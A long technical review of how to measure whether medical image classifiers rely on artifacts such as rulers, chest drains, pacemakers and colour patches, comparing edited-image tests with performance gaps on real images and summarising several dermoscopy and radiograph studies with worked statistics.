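Subgroups ranked from worst to best in the same order on the synthetic images as on the reference (Spearman rank correlation 1.00), while the correlation for the small real set was 0.61. Only seven subgroups had enough data for this comparison. The set that better estimated performance within a subgroup varied with the subgroup's size. In the table, error is the average distance from the reference in the Matthews correlation coefficient, a performance score on which 1 is perfect and 0 is chance.

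| Size of subgroup in the small real set | Error of synthetic images | Error of small real set |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1,500 slices | 0.081 | 0.183 |
| 1,500 slices or more | 0.178 | 0.070 |

The error in a small sample of real images comes mainly from chance, and including more patients would reduce it. Synthetic images differ systematically from real ones, and generating more of them doesn't reduce that difference.

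The result for small subgroups may be too favourable to synthetic images. The researchers trained the generator on 62,829 slices, which made up most of the pool of 87,798 from which they drew both real test sets. The synthetic images therefore derive partly from patients in the reference set, and a hospital with only a small test set would have no such data to train on. The threshold of 1,500 slices also represents only about 17 patients, since the small real set averaged about 90 slices per patient.

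Ibrahim and colleagues advise recalibrating the threshold against real images for each generator, so synthetic images cannot be validated for a cell that has no real ones. They also leave open whether synthetic images can rank different classifiers consistently.

### Matching or weighting the real images

Carriers and non-carriers should be as similar as possible apart from the artifact, with the same diagnosis and similar age, source hospital and difficulty. For radiographs, the direction of the X-rays matters too. In the cardiomegaly study by Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues, sensitivity was 0.59 when the rays passed from back to front and 0.46 when they passed from front to back, the usual set-up for patients who can't stand. If most patients with drains are in bed and most of the others are standing, the natural gap will include this difference.

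Matching means pairing each carrier with a similar non-carrier and discarding the unmatched images. Weighting keeps all the images but counts some more than others. Pfohl and colleagues describe how to weight a whole population to resemble one subgroup, and the same approach works for weighting non-carriers to resemble carriers.

The classifier in the earlier example has a specificity of 0.60 on benign lesions with rulers and 0.85 on those without. Suppose that 80% of the non-carriers are small lesions, with a specificity of 0.90, and 20% are large ones, with 0.65. Among the carriers, 40% are small and 60% are large. To give the non-carriers the same mix, the researcher weights each small one by 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5 and each large one by 0.6 / 0.2 = 3. The non-carriers' specificity becomes 0.4 × 0.90 + 0.6 × 0.65 = 0.75, and the gap shrinks from −0.25 to −0.15. The removal effect in that example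 was −0.10, so other differences between the lesions account for the remaining 0.05.

Weighting makes the estimate less precise. With these weights, 100 non-carriers give only about as much precision as 50 unweighted ones, because the estimate depends so heavily on the 20 large lesions. Weighting non-carriers to resemble carriers suits a comparison with the removal effect, and the reverse weighting suits a comparison with the insertion effect.

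Difficulty is hard to measure, but dermatologists could rate each lesion with the ruler covered. The score of the classifier under test is unsuitable because the ruler has already influenced it, so matching on it would remove part of the effect the researcher wants to find. Any other measure that the artifact's pixels can change, such as an automatic image-quality score, is unsuitable for the same reason.

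To compare real images with an edited-image test, researchers should match patients on the size of the pneumothorax visible in the image, even though a drain shrinks it. The usual advice in causal inference is not to adjust for the consequences of a treatment, but an edited-image test erases only the drain's pixels and leaves the pneumothorax the same size.

Pfohl and colleagues recommend choosing the control variables from knowledge of how the data arose. They also warn that a controlled comparison can make a poor model look acceptable. If a classifier does badly on large lesions because its training data contained few of them, adjusting for size may remove the gap but not the errors. The unadjusted gap should therefore appear beside the adjusted one.

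### Making the edited set mirror the real one

In a removal test, the edited images come from the natural subgroup, so the two sets already match. For an insertion test, the researcher has to choose clean images with the same diagnosis and similar severity, then copy the sizes and positions of real artifacts from the annotations.

The measured effect can depend heavily on which version of an artifact is inserted. Mikołajczyk and colleagues pasted five different rulers, one at a time, into skin images. With a classifier trained on real images, a ruler changed 81 predictions on average, but the median was 29, so one or two of the rulers must have caused most of the changes. Thin black frames around the picture usually switched predictions from malignant to benign, while large frames usually switched them from benign to malignant. An effect measured with one frame may therefore have the wrong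 sign for a natural subgroup that contains many kinds of frame.

The area to edit also needs to be chosen carefully. Nauta and colleagues excluded 131 of their 492 malignant test images because the inserted patch overlapped the lesion. When removing patches, they enlarged the masks slightly, because a rim of leftover colour could lead the inpainting model to restore the patch instead of replacing it with skin.

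Neither the classifier nor the editing model should have been trained on images of the test patients. In *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images*, Gurram, Challagulla and colleagues (2026) assigned images to training or test sets before making any edits. They split the images by patient where they had identifiers, and otherwise by group of near-identical images. Pasted artifacts should also come from outside the training data. If a researcher cuts a ruler out of a training image of a melanoma, the classifier may react more strongly to that ruler than to a new one of the same design.

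### Control edits

A classifier may react to traces of editing instead of to the missing artifact. Gurram and colleagues erased lesions, but their control edit would also work for artifacts. For each erasure, they used the same tool to fill a region of the same shape elsewhere in the picture. In a ruler test, the control would leave the ruler in place and fill a ruler-shaped area of plain skin. If erasing the ruler raises specificity by 0.10 and the control edit raises it by 0.02, the ruler accounts for roughly 0.08.

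Filling plain skin may be easier than filling the area the ruler covered. The "sham edit" in *Inference Dynamics* (2026) avoids this problem by running the original region through the same editing process but keeping the visual cue. If the editor follows written instructions, the researcher can also tell it to change nothing. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) reports this control for 500 images. The model's answers shifted much less than when the editor removed an object, so traces of editing alone could not explain the effect of removal.

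An inserted artifact may also hide useful parts of the image. Nauta and colleagues checked this by filling the area under each inserted patch with artificial skin. The large drops in melanoma probability disappeared, which suggests the patches themselves had caused the drops.

These controls all leave the drain in place, so none of them would reveal whether the editor also erases part of the pneumothorax when it removes the drain. Detecting that requires someone who can read the image.

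### Expert checks, and what invalid edits do to the result

Afaq and Raza (2026), in *Spatially Gated Diffusion for Localized Counterfactual Chest Radiograph Editing*, compared three methods: their new editor, a simpler version of it, and RadEdit, the earlier editor from Pérez-García and colleagues. Each method received the same 240 requests to add or remove one of six findings, such as pneumothorax or an enlarged heart. Two readers judged the edited radiographs without knowing which method had made them. An edit counted as valid if it made the requested change, changed nothing else of note and left an image of acceptable quality.

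| Editor | Valid edits | Requested change made | Unintended change | Kappa between readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New editor | 224 of 240 (93.3%) | 96.7% | 1.7% | 0.82 |
| Simpler version | 220 of 240 (91.7%) | 95.8% | 2.1% | 0.80 |
| RadEdit | 197 of 240 (82.1%) | 92.1% | 7.1% | 0.75 |

These edits changed signs of disease, so the figures don't show how cleanly any of the editors would erase a drain. Afaq and Raza also ran RadEdit themselves, on images from a single source. Validity can be much lower elsewhere. In the study by Gurram and colleagues, specialists accepted only 20 of 36 erased lesions, although the edited images had passed automatic checks.

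If invalid edits leave the artifact in place, they have no effect and pull the average toward zero. A true removal effect of −0.10 would then be measured as −0.093 if 224 of 240 edits were valid, −0.082 if 197 of 240 were, and −0.056 if 20 of 36 were. At the first two rates, this reduction is smaller than the sampling error in most natural subgroups.

Unintended changes can do more harm. Suppose that a visible drain raises sensitivity for pneumothorax by 0.10, and that an editor erases drains with RadEdit's failure rates. In 19 of 240 images the editor leaves the drain in place, so sensitivity doesn't change. In 17 others it also erases part of the pneumothorax, and sensitivity falls by 0.60. In the remaining 204, sensitivity falls by the true effect of 0.10. The average fall is (204 × 0.10 + 17 × 0.60) / 240 = 0.13, so the invalid edits exaggerate the drain's effect instead of diluting it.

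Experts may reject edits of large or awkwardly placed artifacts more often than others, so the accepted images may no longer represent the natural subgroup. A researcher should therefore report the effect separately for all edits and for the accepted ones. If the accepted images are not representative, the researcher should compare their effect with the natural gap for the original versions of those images.

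## Measuring agreement across several models

Suppose a classifier has a removal effect of −0.10 and a natural gap of −0.12. The two numbers are close, but one model isn't enough to show that the edited-image test predicts errors on real images. The test predicts those errors only if models with larger edited-image effects also have larger natural gaps, and checking this requires running both tests on several models.

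### Getting a range of models

The easiest way to get more models is to retrain the same one with a different random seed, the number that sets the starting weights, among other things. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) describes 50 image classifiers that differed only in their seed and had almost the same accuracy, about 75.9%. It reports that models with matching scores on ordinary tests can behave very differently on tests of a particular weakness. In one experiment, the researchers built 1,000 genetic predictors of eye pressure that differed in which variants they used from each group of near-duplicates. The predictors did about equally well on British people but varied far more on others, and the rank correlation between performance on the two groups was only 0.135. Two skin classifiers with equal accuracy may likewise rely on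 rulers to different degrees.

Changing the training bias usually gives the widest range of reliance, though training several architectures also adds variety. To change the bias, the researcher selects training images so that the artifact appears in, say, 50%, 75% or 100% of the diseased cases. This also changes which patients are in the training data, so the models may differ in skill as well as in reliance.

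In *Detecting Shortcut Learning for Fair Medical AI using Shortcut Testing*, Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2022) avoided that problem by keeping the images the same. They gave a chest X-ray classifier a second task, predicting the patient's age, and varied how strongly this task encouraged or discouraged the network from representing age. They trained five models at each of 25 settings, for a total of 125. The same method could vary how much a network represents rulers.

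They then compared how well each model represented age with how much its error rates differed by age. In data where they had strengthened the link between age and disease, models that represented age better were less fair, with a rank correlation of 0.67 in absolute value. The correlation was 0.22 in the original data and not significant in balanced data. Models trained on different datasets could represent age equally well but differ greatly in fairness. Among models that predicted age to within about nine years, the average unfairness score was 0.0016 after training on balanced data and 0.0384 after training on biased data. A relationship between two measures within one dataset may therefore not hold across datasets.

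Agreement also looks better when the models differ widely in how much they rely on the artifact. It is easier to tell a fully biased model from an unbiased one than to choose between two models a hospital might buy. A comparison meant to help with that choice should include models that differ as little as the hospital's candidates do.

### Agreement in sign, order and size

Here are invented results for five classifiers on benign lesions with rulers:

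| Model | Edited-image effect | Natural gap |
|---|---|---|
| A | +0.01 | −0.04 |
| B | −0.03 | −0.08 |
| C | −0.06 | −0.17 |
| D | −0.10 | −0.15 |
| E | −0.17 | −0.31 |

Sign agreement is the share of models for which both numbers are positive or both are negative. Here it is four out of five, and model A is the exception. Rulers seem to help it slightly in tests that insert or erase them, but it does worse on real images with rulers.

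Kendall's tau measures agreement in order. A pair of models is concordant if both tests put the two models in the same order, and discordant if they put them in opposite orders. Then

tau = (concordant pairs − discordant pairs) / all pairs

Five models make ten pairs. Only the pair C and D is discordant, so tau is (9 − 1) / 10 = 0.80. Tau is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for unrelated orders.

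Pearson's r measures how closely the points lie to a straight line, and here it is 0.96. The mean absolute error, the average distance between each model's two numbers, is 0.08. That is large compared with the average natural gap of −0.15.

The calibration slope comes from fitting a line that predicts the natural gap from the edited-image effect. For these models the line is

predicted natural gap = −0.05 + 1.44 × edited-image effect

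If the edited-image effect predicted the natural gap without correction, the slope would be 1 and the constant 0. With a slope of 1.44, a model whose edited-image effect is 0.10 larger than another's tends to have a natural gap about 0.14 larger.

Each measure is useful for a different decision:

| Measure | Value here | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Sign agreement | 4 of 5 | Whether to expect more or fewer errors on real images with the artifact |
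| Kendall's tau | 0.80 | Which model to choose |
| Pearson's r | 0.96 | Whether a straight-line forecast is worth trying |
| Mean absolute error | 0.08 | Whether to use the edited-image effect as an estimate of the natural gap |
| Calibration slope | 1.44 | How to rescale the effect before using it as an estimate |

Case mix affects these measures differently. If case mix lowered every model's natural gap by 0.15 and nothing else caused disagreement, tau, r and the slope would all be 1, but the mean absolute error would be 0.15. The edited-image test would then rank the models perfectly but estimate each one's natural gap poorly. Case mix worsens the ranking only when it affects some models more than others.

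### Pacemakers, drains and rulers at three levels of bias

In *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation*, Weng, Pegios and colleagues tested nine medical classifiers on real and edited images. They studied three pairs of artifact and diagnosis: pacemakers and an enlarged heart in CheXpert, drains and pneumothorax in NIH-CXR14, and rulers and malignancy in the ISIC 2018 skin images. For each pair they built three training sets, in which 100%, 75% or 50% of the diseased images showed the artifact, and trained one ResNet-18 classifier on each set.

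Each classifier was then tested on two sets of real images. The biased set had the same link between artifact and disease as the training set. In the balanced set, half the images showed the artifact and half showed the disease, with no link between the two. The drop in AUROC from the biased set to the balanced set indicates how much the classifier had gained from the link.

For the edited-image test, the researchers edited every image in the balanced set, removing the artifact where it was present and adding it where it was absent. Their editor, FastDiME, is a diffusion model, which generates images by gradually removing noise. A second network that recognises the artifact guides the edits, and an automatic mask confines them to a small region. The researchers trained this second network only on diseased images to keep the editor from altering signs of the disease along with the artifact.

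The table gives the mean absolute change in predicted probability and the mean signed change, which is positive if the artifact raised the disease score on average.

| Artifact | Diseased training images with it | AUROC drop, real images | Mean absolute change, edited images | Signed change, removal | Signed change, insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pacemaker | 100% | 0.40 | 0.36 | +0.40 | +0.26 |
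| Pacemaker | 75% | 0.09 | 0.15 | +0.14 | +0.03 |
| Pacemaker | 50% | −0.01 | 0.12 | −0.01 | +0.02 |
| Drain | 100% | 0.33 | 0.13 | +0.04 | +0.22 |
| Drain | 75% | 0.14 | 0.07 | +0.01 | +0.10 |
| Drain | 50% | −0.01 | 0.03 | −0.01 | +0.02 |
| Ruler | 100% | 0.28 | 0.19 | +0.15 | +0.20 |
| Ruler | 75% | 0.04 | 0.10 | +0.01 | +0.09 |
| Ruler | 50% | 0.02 | 0.09 | −0.04 | +0.03 |

For each artifact, the AUROC drop and the mean absolute change rank the three classifiers in the same order. Two measures would rank three models identically by chance one time in six, and for all three artifacts one time in 216. So the edited-image test detects differences in reliance when they are this large.

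The agreement is weaker when all nine classifiers are pooled. Of the 36 pairs, 27 are concordant, 8 are discordant and one is tied, which gives a tau of about 0.53. Each discordant pair involves two different artifacts. Pearson's r is 0.77, but it falls to 0.59 without the most biased pacemaker model. Even if the nine points were independent, the 95% interval for 0.77 would run from about 0.21 to 0.95.

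The most biased pacemaker and drain models have similar AUROC drops, 0.40 and 0.33, but their mean absolute changes are 0.36 and 0.13. The mismatch may be due more to the AUROC drop than to the edits. All three fully biased models scored 0.98 on their biased test sets, so their drops depend entirely on their AUROC on balanced images, which is low if the disease is hard to see. Pneumothorax seems to have been hard for these classifiers, since even the one trained on balanced data reached only 0.71 on the balanced set. The fully biased drain model scored 0.65 on the same images, so training on biased data lowered its AUROC by just 0.06. The same comparison gives a reduction of 0.15 for both the pacemaker and ruler models. The drain model was therefore the least affected of the three, as it was in the edited-image test.

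Neither version of the AUROC comparison measures a natural gap, because the balanced set mixes the two diagnoses and also mixes images with and without the artifact. A drop in AUROC doesn't show whether the errors were missed cases or false alarms, and Weng and colleagues treat AUROC only as an indicator. For example, if pacemakers often appeared with text markers, the drop wouldn't show which of the two the classifier had used. The drain labels for images without pneumothorax are also uncertain because they came from a drain detector, as in the study by Pedersen and colleagues.

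Mean absolute change can also mislead. For the three classifiers trained on balanced data, the artifact was of little use in predicting the label, yet their predictions changed by 0.03 to 0.12 on average. Their signed changes were all between −0.04 and +0.03, so increases and decreases mostly cancelled out. These changes probably came from side effects of editing or from responses to the artifact that varied between images. Judged by absolute change alone, the balanced pacemaker model (0.12) might appear to rely on its artifact about as much as the fully biased drain model (0.13).

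Averaging the signed changes for removal and insertion, which carry equal weight in a balanced set, improves agreement with the AUROC drop. Tau rises from 0.53 to about 0.75, and r from 0.77 to 0.91. Rounding in the published figures could reverse the order of one or two pairs of models, and nine models are too few to establish that signed changes are always better.

Averaging hides differences between the effects of inserting an artifact and removing one. In the fully biased drain model, inserting a drain raised the pneumothorax score by 0.22, but removing one lowered it by only 0.04. The editor may have left enough of the drain for the classifier to detect, or the scores may have been so high that losing some of the evidence hardly changed them.

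AUROC on the edited images also suggests that some edits were incomplete. Reversing the artifact in every image of a balanced set leaves the set balanced, so complete edits should hardly change AUROC. For the fully biased ruler model, AUROC rose from 0.70 to 0.79. That could happen if many of the edited images had only a faint or partial ruler, because a weaker misleading signal distorts the ranking less.

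### A real-image measure that misses the shortcut

Xing, Rasal and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models*, found a case where the results on edited images changed greatly but the result on real images barely changed. They trained classifiers at ten levels of bias, each tying effusion (fluid around the lung) more strongly to the view in which X-rays pass from back to front. Then they edited each test image to look as if it had been taken from the other view.

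The share of predictions that changed rose from 11% without added bias to 47% at the highest level of bias. A control that flipped, shifted or recoloured the images without changing the view showed no such rise. AUROC on real images stayed between 0.72 and 0.84.

In a related experiment with three levels of bias, Xing and colleagues also reported a gap between groups of real images, the difference between AUROC in one view and AUROC in the other:

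| Bias level | Predictions changed by editing the view | AUROC difference between views |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 7.0% | 0.081 |
| 0.75 | 25.3% | 0.062 |
| 0.95 | 59.3% | 0.084 |

The last column cannot show that the shortcut was harmless on real images, because AUROC within one view compares only images that share that view. If the classifier adds 0.30 to the effusion score of every back-to-front image, their order stays the same, and so does their AUROC. For the same reason, the scale bars in the study by Winkler and colleagues sharply reduced specificity but lowered AUROC only slightly. The natural gap within one diagnosis would reveal the problem, because the added 0.30 would push some healthy patients' scores over the cut-off.

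View also differs from a ruler or a drain because every radiograph has a view, and changing it alters the whole image. But the same mistake is possible with artifacts, because a classifier can depend heavily on drains and still have the same AUROC on images with drains as on images without them.

### Scanner and sex: a closer match between edited and real results

Stammel, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) made a more direct comparison in *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models*. They trained pneumonia classifiers on PadChest radiographs from only one make of scanner, Philips or IDC, or from only one recorded sex. They then measured how each classifier's performance changed on real images from the other group, and on images from the training group's test set that they had edited to look like the other group's.

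The editor was a generative model trained on images from both groups, without diagnosis labels or images of the test patients. It encoded an image, changed the scanner or sex, and decoded the result in a way meant to preserve the patient's anatomy. A hospital could use such an editor if it had many images from a new scanner but few with diagnoses.

To reduce differences in case mix, the researchers sampled the real images so that both groups had the same share of pneumonia cases and the same mix of four age bands. The edited set had the same size and share of pneumonia cases as the matched real set. Equal shares mattered because they measured performance by average precision. This metric rewards a classifier for ranking diseased cases above healthy ones but, unlike AUROC, also depends on how common the disease is. The researchers didn't match for pneumonia severity, so some difference in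 case mix may remain.

The scanner and sex comparisons each used 18 classifiers, one for each combination of three architectures, three seeds and two training groups. Changing both attributes at once gave four training groups and 36 classifiers. The researchers also trained nine classifiers to grade breast density in mammograms from one scanner and tested each on mammograms from three other scanners, which gave 27 pairs of results. For these tests, they measured performance by AUROC and matched the groups on breast density.

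| Change | Pairs of results | Pearson's r | Kendall's tau | Same sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner, chest X-ray | 18 | 0.93 | 0.49 | 100% |
| Recorded sex, chest X-ray | 18 | 0.85 | 0.70 | 83% |
| Scanner and sex, chest X-ray | 36 | 0.95 | 0.83 | 100% |
| Scanner, mammography | 27 | 0.69 | 0.53 | 96% |

Simple distortions such as blurring or sharpening were much worse at predicting the real changes. For the chest X-ray scanners, the best distortion reached an r of 0.30 and a tau of 0.13.

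The scanner result has a very high r but a mediocre tau. Classifiers trained on IDC images got worse on Philips images, whereas those trained on Philips images got better on IDC images. The results therefore form two clusters of nine, and two distant clusters give a high r even if the points within each are in random order.

Tau was 0.49, about what it would be if the two clusters didn't overlap and the order within each were random. The 18 classifiers make 153 pairs, and the 81 that compare classifiers from different clusters would all be concordant. The other 72 would cancel out on average, so tau would be 81 / 153 = 0.53. The edited images therefore seem to have predicted which change of scanner would do harm, but not which of nine similar classifiers it would harm most, so the test would have been little help to a hospital choosing among those nine.

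For recorded sex, tau was 0.70, which is higher than two separate clusters alone would produce. The edited images apparently gave some information about individual classifiers, although they indicated the wrong direction for about one classifier in six.

Stammel and colleagues give no p-values for these correlations because the pooled results are not fully independent: many share an architecture, a training procedure or a set of test patients. The 27 mammography results, for example, come from only nine classifiers, so a significance test that treated them as independent would overstate the strength of the evidence.

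The edited images were less accurate at predicting the size of the change in mammography. They correctly predicted a loss of performance in almost every case but underestimated it, especially for the Senograph 2000D scanner, where the mean absolute error was 0.031. A calibration slope might correct this, but estimating the slope would require labelled real images from the new scanner, which the method is meant to make unnecessary.

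Mean absolute error can also be lower for a test that gets the direction of change wrong. For the Philips-trained classifiers on IDC images, blurring had an error of 0.031, compared with 0.032 for the edited images. But the edited images correctly indicated an improvement, while blurring and the other simple distortions did not.

These correlations are for scanner and sex, and can't be assumed to hold for pasted artifacts such as rulers or drains. A scanner affects the brightness and texture of the whole image, while a ruler is a separate object that may cover part of the skin. The recorded-sex edits may change several things at once, including anatomy and the way the radiographer took the picture. The classifiers also fail for different reasons. A classifier trained only on Philips images can't learn to associate one make of scanner with pneumonia, because its training data include no other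 make. It fails on the other scanner because those images differ from the ones it was trained on. A classifier that relies on drains was trained on many images containing them and learned to treat them as evidence of disease.

### Synthetic weather and real weather

Research on street scenes gives another reason to look at each kind of edit separately. In *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) compared models that label every pixel as road, car, pedestrian and so on. They tested the models on clear images to which they had added 15 kinds of artificial damage, such as noise, blur and fake snow, and on real photographs taken in snow, fog, rain or darkness.

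Average performance on the artificial images correlated with performance on the real ones at 0.759. For individual conditions, the correlation varied widely:

| Artificial change | Real condition | Pearson's r |
|---|---|---|
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

Artificial snow predicted performance in real snow well, even though Agnihotri and colleagues note that the two look different to a person. Artificial frost predicted performance in real fog better than artificial fog did. How realistic an edit looks is therefore an unreliable guide to how well it predicts, and a good result for one artifact is little evidence of a good result for another.

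These correlations are also easier to achieve than one between an edited-image effect and a natural gap, because they compare the models' scores rather than changes in those scores. A model that is good at street scenes in general will tend to score well on both sets. Similarly, skin-lesion classifiers' accuracy on images with pasted rulers would correlate with their accuracy on images with real rulers even if none of them used the ruler, because stronger classifiers would do better on both. Subtracting each model's accuracy on images without the artifact removes much of the influence of general ability.

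### How noise lowers the correlation, and how it can raise it

Subtraction also makes the numbers noisier, and noise can hide a real relationship. Reliability is the share of the variation between models' measured results that reflects true differences between the models. If the errors in the two tests are unrelated, then

observed r = true r × √(reliability of one test × reliability of the other)

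Random errors increase the spread of both sets of results but, on average, don't make them vary together, so the observed correlation shrinks. Suppose the true correlation is 0.9, the edited-image effect has a reliability of 0.9 and the natural gap has a reliability of 0.5. The observed correlation would be about 0.9 × √0.45 = 0.60. A researcher might call that a moderate relationship even though the edited-image test is an excellent predictor.

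A reliability of 0.5 is realistic for a natural gap. With 100 images per cell and 80% accuracy, the gap has a standard error of about 0.057. If the standard deviation of the models' true gaps is also 0.057, half of the measured variance is noise. The actual reliability may be somewhat higher, because images that are hard for every model move all the gaps in the same direction without changing their order.

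A researcher can estimate reliability by splitting the real images at random into two halves, computing every model's natural gap in each half, and correlating the two sets of gaps. This correlation is the reliability with half as many images, so the reliability of the full set will be higher. For example, a correlation of 0.33 between the halves corresponds to a reliability of about 0.50 for the full set.

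Dividing the observed correlation by the square root in the formula gives an estimate of the true correlation, but the estimate can be very unstable. *Why many studies of individual differences with inhibition tasks may not localize correlations* reports a simulation based on psychological tests in which the true correlation was 0.80. The corrected values ranged from 0.38 to 1.72, although no correlation can exceed 1. Reporting the observed correlation alongside the reliabilities is safer, as is collecting more real images if the reliability is low.

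Noise in the edited-image effect flattens the calibration slope too. If the true slope is 1 and the effect has a reliability of 0.9, the fitted slope will be about 0.9. Noise in the natural gap makes the slope less certain but doesn't flatten it.

As *Corruption of the Pearson correlation coefficient by measurement error* explains, correlated measurement errors can also inflate a correlation. This is a risk when the removal effect and the natural gap come from the same images, because both include the accuracy on real images with the artifact. If a model makes a few extra mistakes on those images by chance, both numbers become more negative, and the two tests seem to agree. With enough images, a researcher can avoid this by splitting the natural subgroup at random and using one half for the removal test and the other for the natural gap.

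## What the dermoscopy studies found

Most dermoscopy studies tested one to three classifiers, too few to show whether edited images rank models correctly. Some include both real and edited images with the same artifact, which is enough to separate the artifact's effect from case mix in the performance gap between real images with and without the artifact. The classifiers mostly date from 2018 to 2023, so their error rates are a poor guide to current products.

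### Colour patches beside harmless lesions

Nauta and colleagues collected 2,506 malignant and 19,298 benign images from the ISIC archive, in which coloured patches appear only beside benign lesions. They took a VGG16 network (a 2014 design) that had already learned general visual features from other photographs, and trained only its final layers on a random 80% of the images. To erase patches, they used an inpainting network trained first on photographs of celebrities' faces, then on dermoscopy images without patches so that it would fill any hole with skin.

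They later erased the patches from the training images too, and trained a second classifier on the edited set. The table splits the natural gap for both classifiers, using only benign test images.

| Benign test images | Original classifier | Retrained classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Specificity with a real patch | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Specificity after erasing the patch | 0.788 | 0.993 |
| Specificity on images that never had a patch | 0.537 | 0.586 |
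| **Natural gap** | **0.462** | **0.413** |
| Removal effect | 0.211 | 0.006 |
| Case-mix difference | 0.251 | 0.407 |

The gap in specificity is positive because the patch is associated with the correct label, benign. For the original classifier, removing the patch eliminates less than half of the gap. The test set contained about 1,800 benign images with a patch and 2,100 without, so chance can account for only about two percentage points. Editing error matters a little more. Inpainting random ellipses raised specificity by 0.022. If erasing a patch has the same side effect, the true removal effect is 0.233 and the case-mix difference is 0.229, so each accounts for about half the gap.

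The classifier's specificity was nearly perfect on the 46% of benign images with a patch and close to 0.5 on the rest. Its overall specificity of 0.750 averages the two groups, so it does not show this difference.

The two tests lead to opposite conclusions about the retrained classifier. The gap on real images shrank by just 0.049, which suggests that retraining achieved little, but the removal effect almost vanished. The removal test is the better guide here because the question is what the patch does to these images. With specificity so close to 1, a remaining effect could go undetected, but the predicted probabilities barely changed either. Their mean absolute change fell from 0.268 to 0.044, and the increases and decreases nearly cancelled out.

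The case-mix difference grew from 0.251 to 0.407 after retraining, even though the lesions were the same, because it depends on the classifier as well as the lesions. The original classifier could recognise many benign images by their patch, so learning what else they had in common would have improved its predictions little. The retrained classifier had to learn features other than the patch. The two classifiers' predictions correlated at 0.97 on benign images without patches and 0.95 on malignant images, but at only 0.52 on images with patches, so retraining mainly changed the predictions for images with patches.

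Nauta and colleagues suggest that the difference arises because the lesions in images with patches are easier to classify. These figures would fit that explanation, but they would also fit other things those images might share, such as a camera, a clinic or an age group. The random split could also have put photographs of one patient in both the training and test sets.

Nauta and colleagues also raise the possibility that the retrained classifier might have learned to treat traces of inpainting as a sign of a harmless lesion, because all the inpainted skin in the new training set was in benign images. They found little evidence of this, though inpainting random ellipses shifted this classifier towards "benign" about twice as much as the original one, raising specificity by 0.046 and lowering sensitivity by 0.075. Even so, correcting for a shift of that size would leave a removal effect of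 only about 0.05 and a case-mix difference of 0.36. Traces of inpainting also can't explain the 0.999 on images with real patches, which contain no inpainted skin.

A few of the random ellipses happened to erase ruler markings, and the predicted melanoma probability dropped. Rulers are more common beside malignant lesions in this collection, so the classifier may have learned a second shortcut that the study wasn't designed to measure.

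### The same patches beside melanomas

The dangerous case is a melanoma image with a patch, because the classifier may call it benign. When Nauta and colleagues cut patches out of benign images and pasted them into malignant ones, the original classifier's sensitivity fell from 0.886 to 0.191, and the retrained classifier's fell from 0.839 to 0.512.

The archive has no malignant image with a patch, so neither drop can be confirmed on real images. The predictions could err in either direction. If clinicians place patches beside lesions that look harmless, a melanoma with a patch would also look harmless, and sensitivity could be lower than 0.191. If patches instead tend to appear in sharp, well-lit photographs, sensitivity could be higher.

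The retrained classifier's drop of 0.327 needs explaining because the classifier saw no patches in training. Nauta and colleagues had already ruled out that the patches hid useful skin. They suggest that the predictions became unreliable because patches were now "out-of-distribution", meaning unlike anything in the training data. But unreliable predictions might be expected to move in both directions, and 93.4% of these moved towards "benign". One possible reason is that retraining adjusted only the final layers. The frozen layers still detected bright coloured shapes, and nothing in the new training set taught the final layers to give those shapes no weight.

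One classifier had a removal effect of 0.006 on benign images, but inserting a patch into malignant images changed a third of its predictions. The benign lesions with real patches scored far below the cut-off with or without the patch, so removing it could not change their diagnosis. Many melanomas scored close to the cut-off, where a patch could change the diagnosis. A near-zero removal effect for one diagnosis is therefore weak evidence that a classifier ignores the artifact in the other.

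### Black frames, rulers and a red circle

One way to test the out-of-distribution explanation is to insert an object that occurs in no real image and see whether it harms predictions as much as a familiar artifact does. Mikołajczyk, Grochowski and Kwasigroch (2020) included such an object in *Towards explainable classifiers using the counterfactual approach*. They trained DenseNet121, another convolutional network, to separate benign from malignant lesions, with an AUROC of 0.869. They then inserted a black frame, a ruler or a red circle into test images. Frames and rulers are common in dermoscopy collections, but red circles don't occur in the ones they considered.

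| Inserted object | Average change, benign images | Average change, malignant images | Largest change in any image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black frame | 32.0 points | 30.8 points | 63.7 points |
| Ruler | 1.2 points | 2.2 points | 22.0 points |
| Red circle | 1.5 points | 2.3 points | 15.5 points |

The changes are in percentage points of predicted probability. On average, the ruler had no more effect than a meaningless red circle, so these averages are not evidence that the network had learned anything about rulers in particular. They also don't suggest that every unfamiliar object causes a large change. The frame, however, raised the number of benign images that the network classified as malignant from 31 to 228. The 197 extra false alarms are 22% of the 884 images in the comparison.

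The 2020 study used frames of only one size and position. This limits the result because, in the later study from Mikołajczyk's group that compared several frames, thin ones usually pushed predictions towards "benign". The 2020 study also did not measure errors on real images with frames, so it did not test its prediction of false alarms.

### Real dark corners

Black frames look much like dark corners. In *Dermoscopic dark corner artifacts removal*, Pewton, Cassidy and colleagues (2024) tested classifiers on 4,124 real images with dark corners, half of them melanomas. A network they trained only on clean images correctly classified 82% of other clean images but 57% of the images with dark corners, where guessing would give 50%.

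They then filled in the corners with two older inpainting algorithms, Navier–Stokes and Telea, which extend the colours at the edge of a hole inwards. Either one raised accuracy from 57% to 59%. The removal effect therefore accounts for 2 points of the 25-point fall from 82% to 57%, and case mix and editing error account for the other 23. The fall is calculated for both diagnoses together because the paper gives only a combined accuracy for the clean images.

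Pooling also makes the corners look less important than they are. With Telea, specificity rose from 0.23 to 0.34 while sensitivity fell from 0.90 to 0.84, so the two changes partly cancelled out in the pooled result.

Pewton and colleagues assembled their images in a way that makes a large case-mix difference likely. In their starting collection, dark corners were more common in melanoma images. To balance the test set, they added 1,493 images of other lesions that the collection had left out, and these make up 72% of the non-melanoma test images. They also put all the dark-corner images into the test set, which left the training set short of melanomas, so they added 220 clean melanoma images from a separate collection, Fitzpatrick 17k. The clean and dark-corner images therefore differ in origin, and how they differ depends on the diagnosis.

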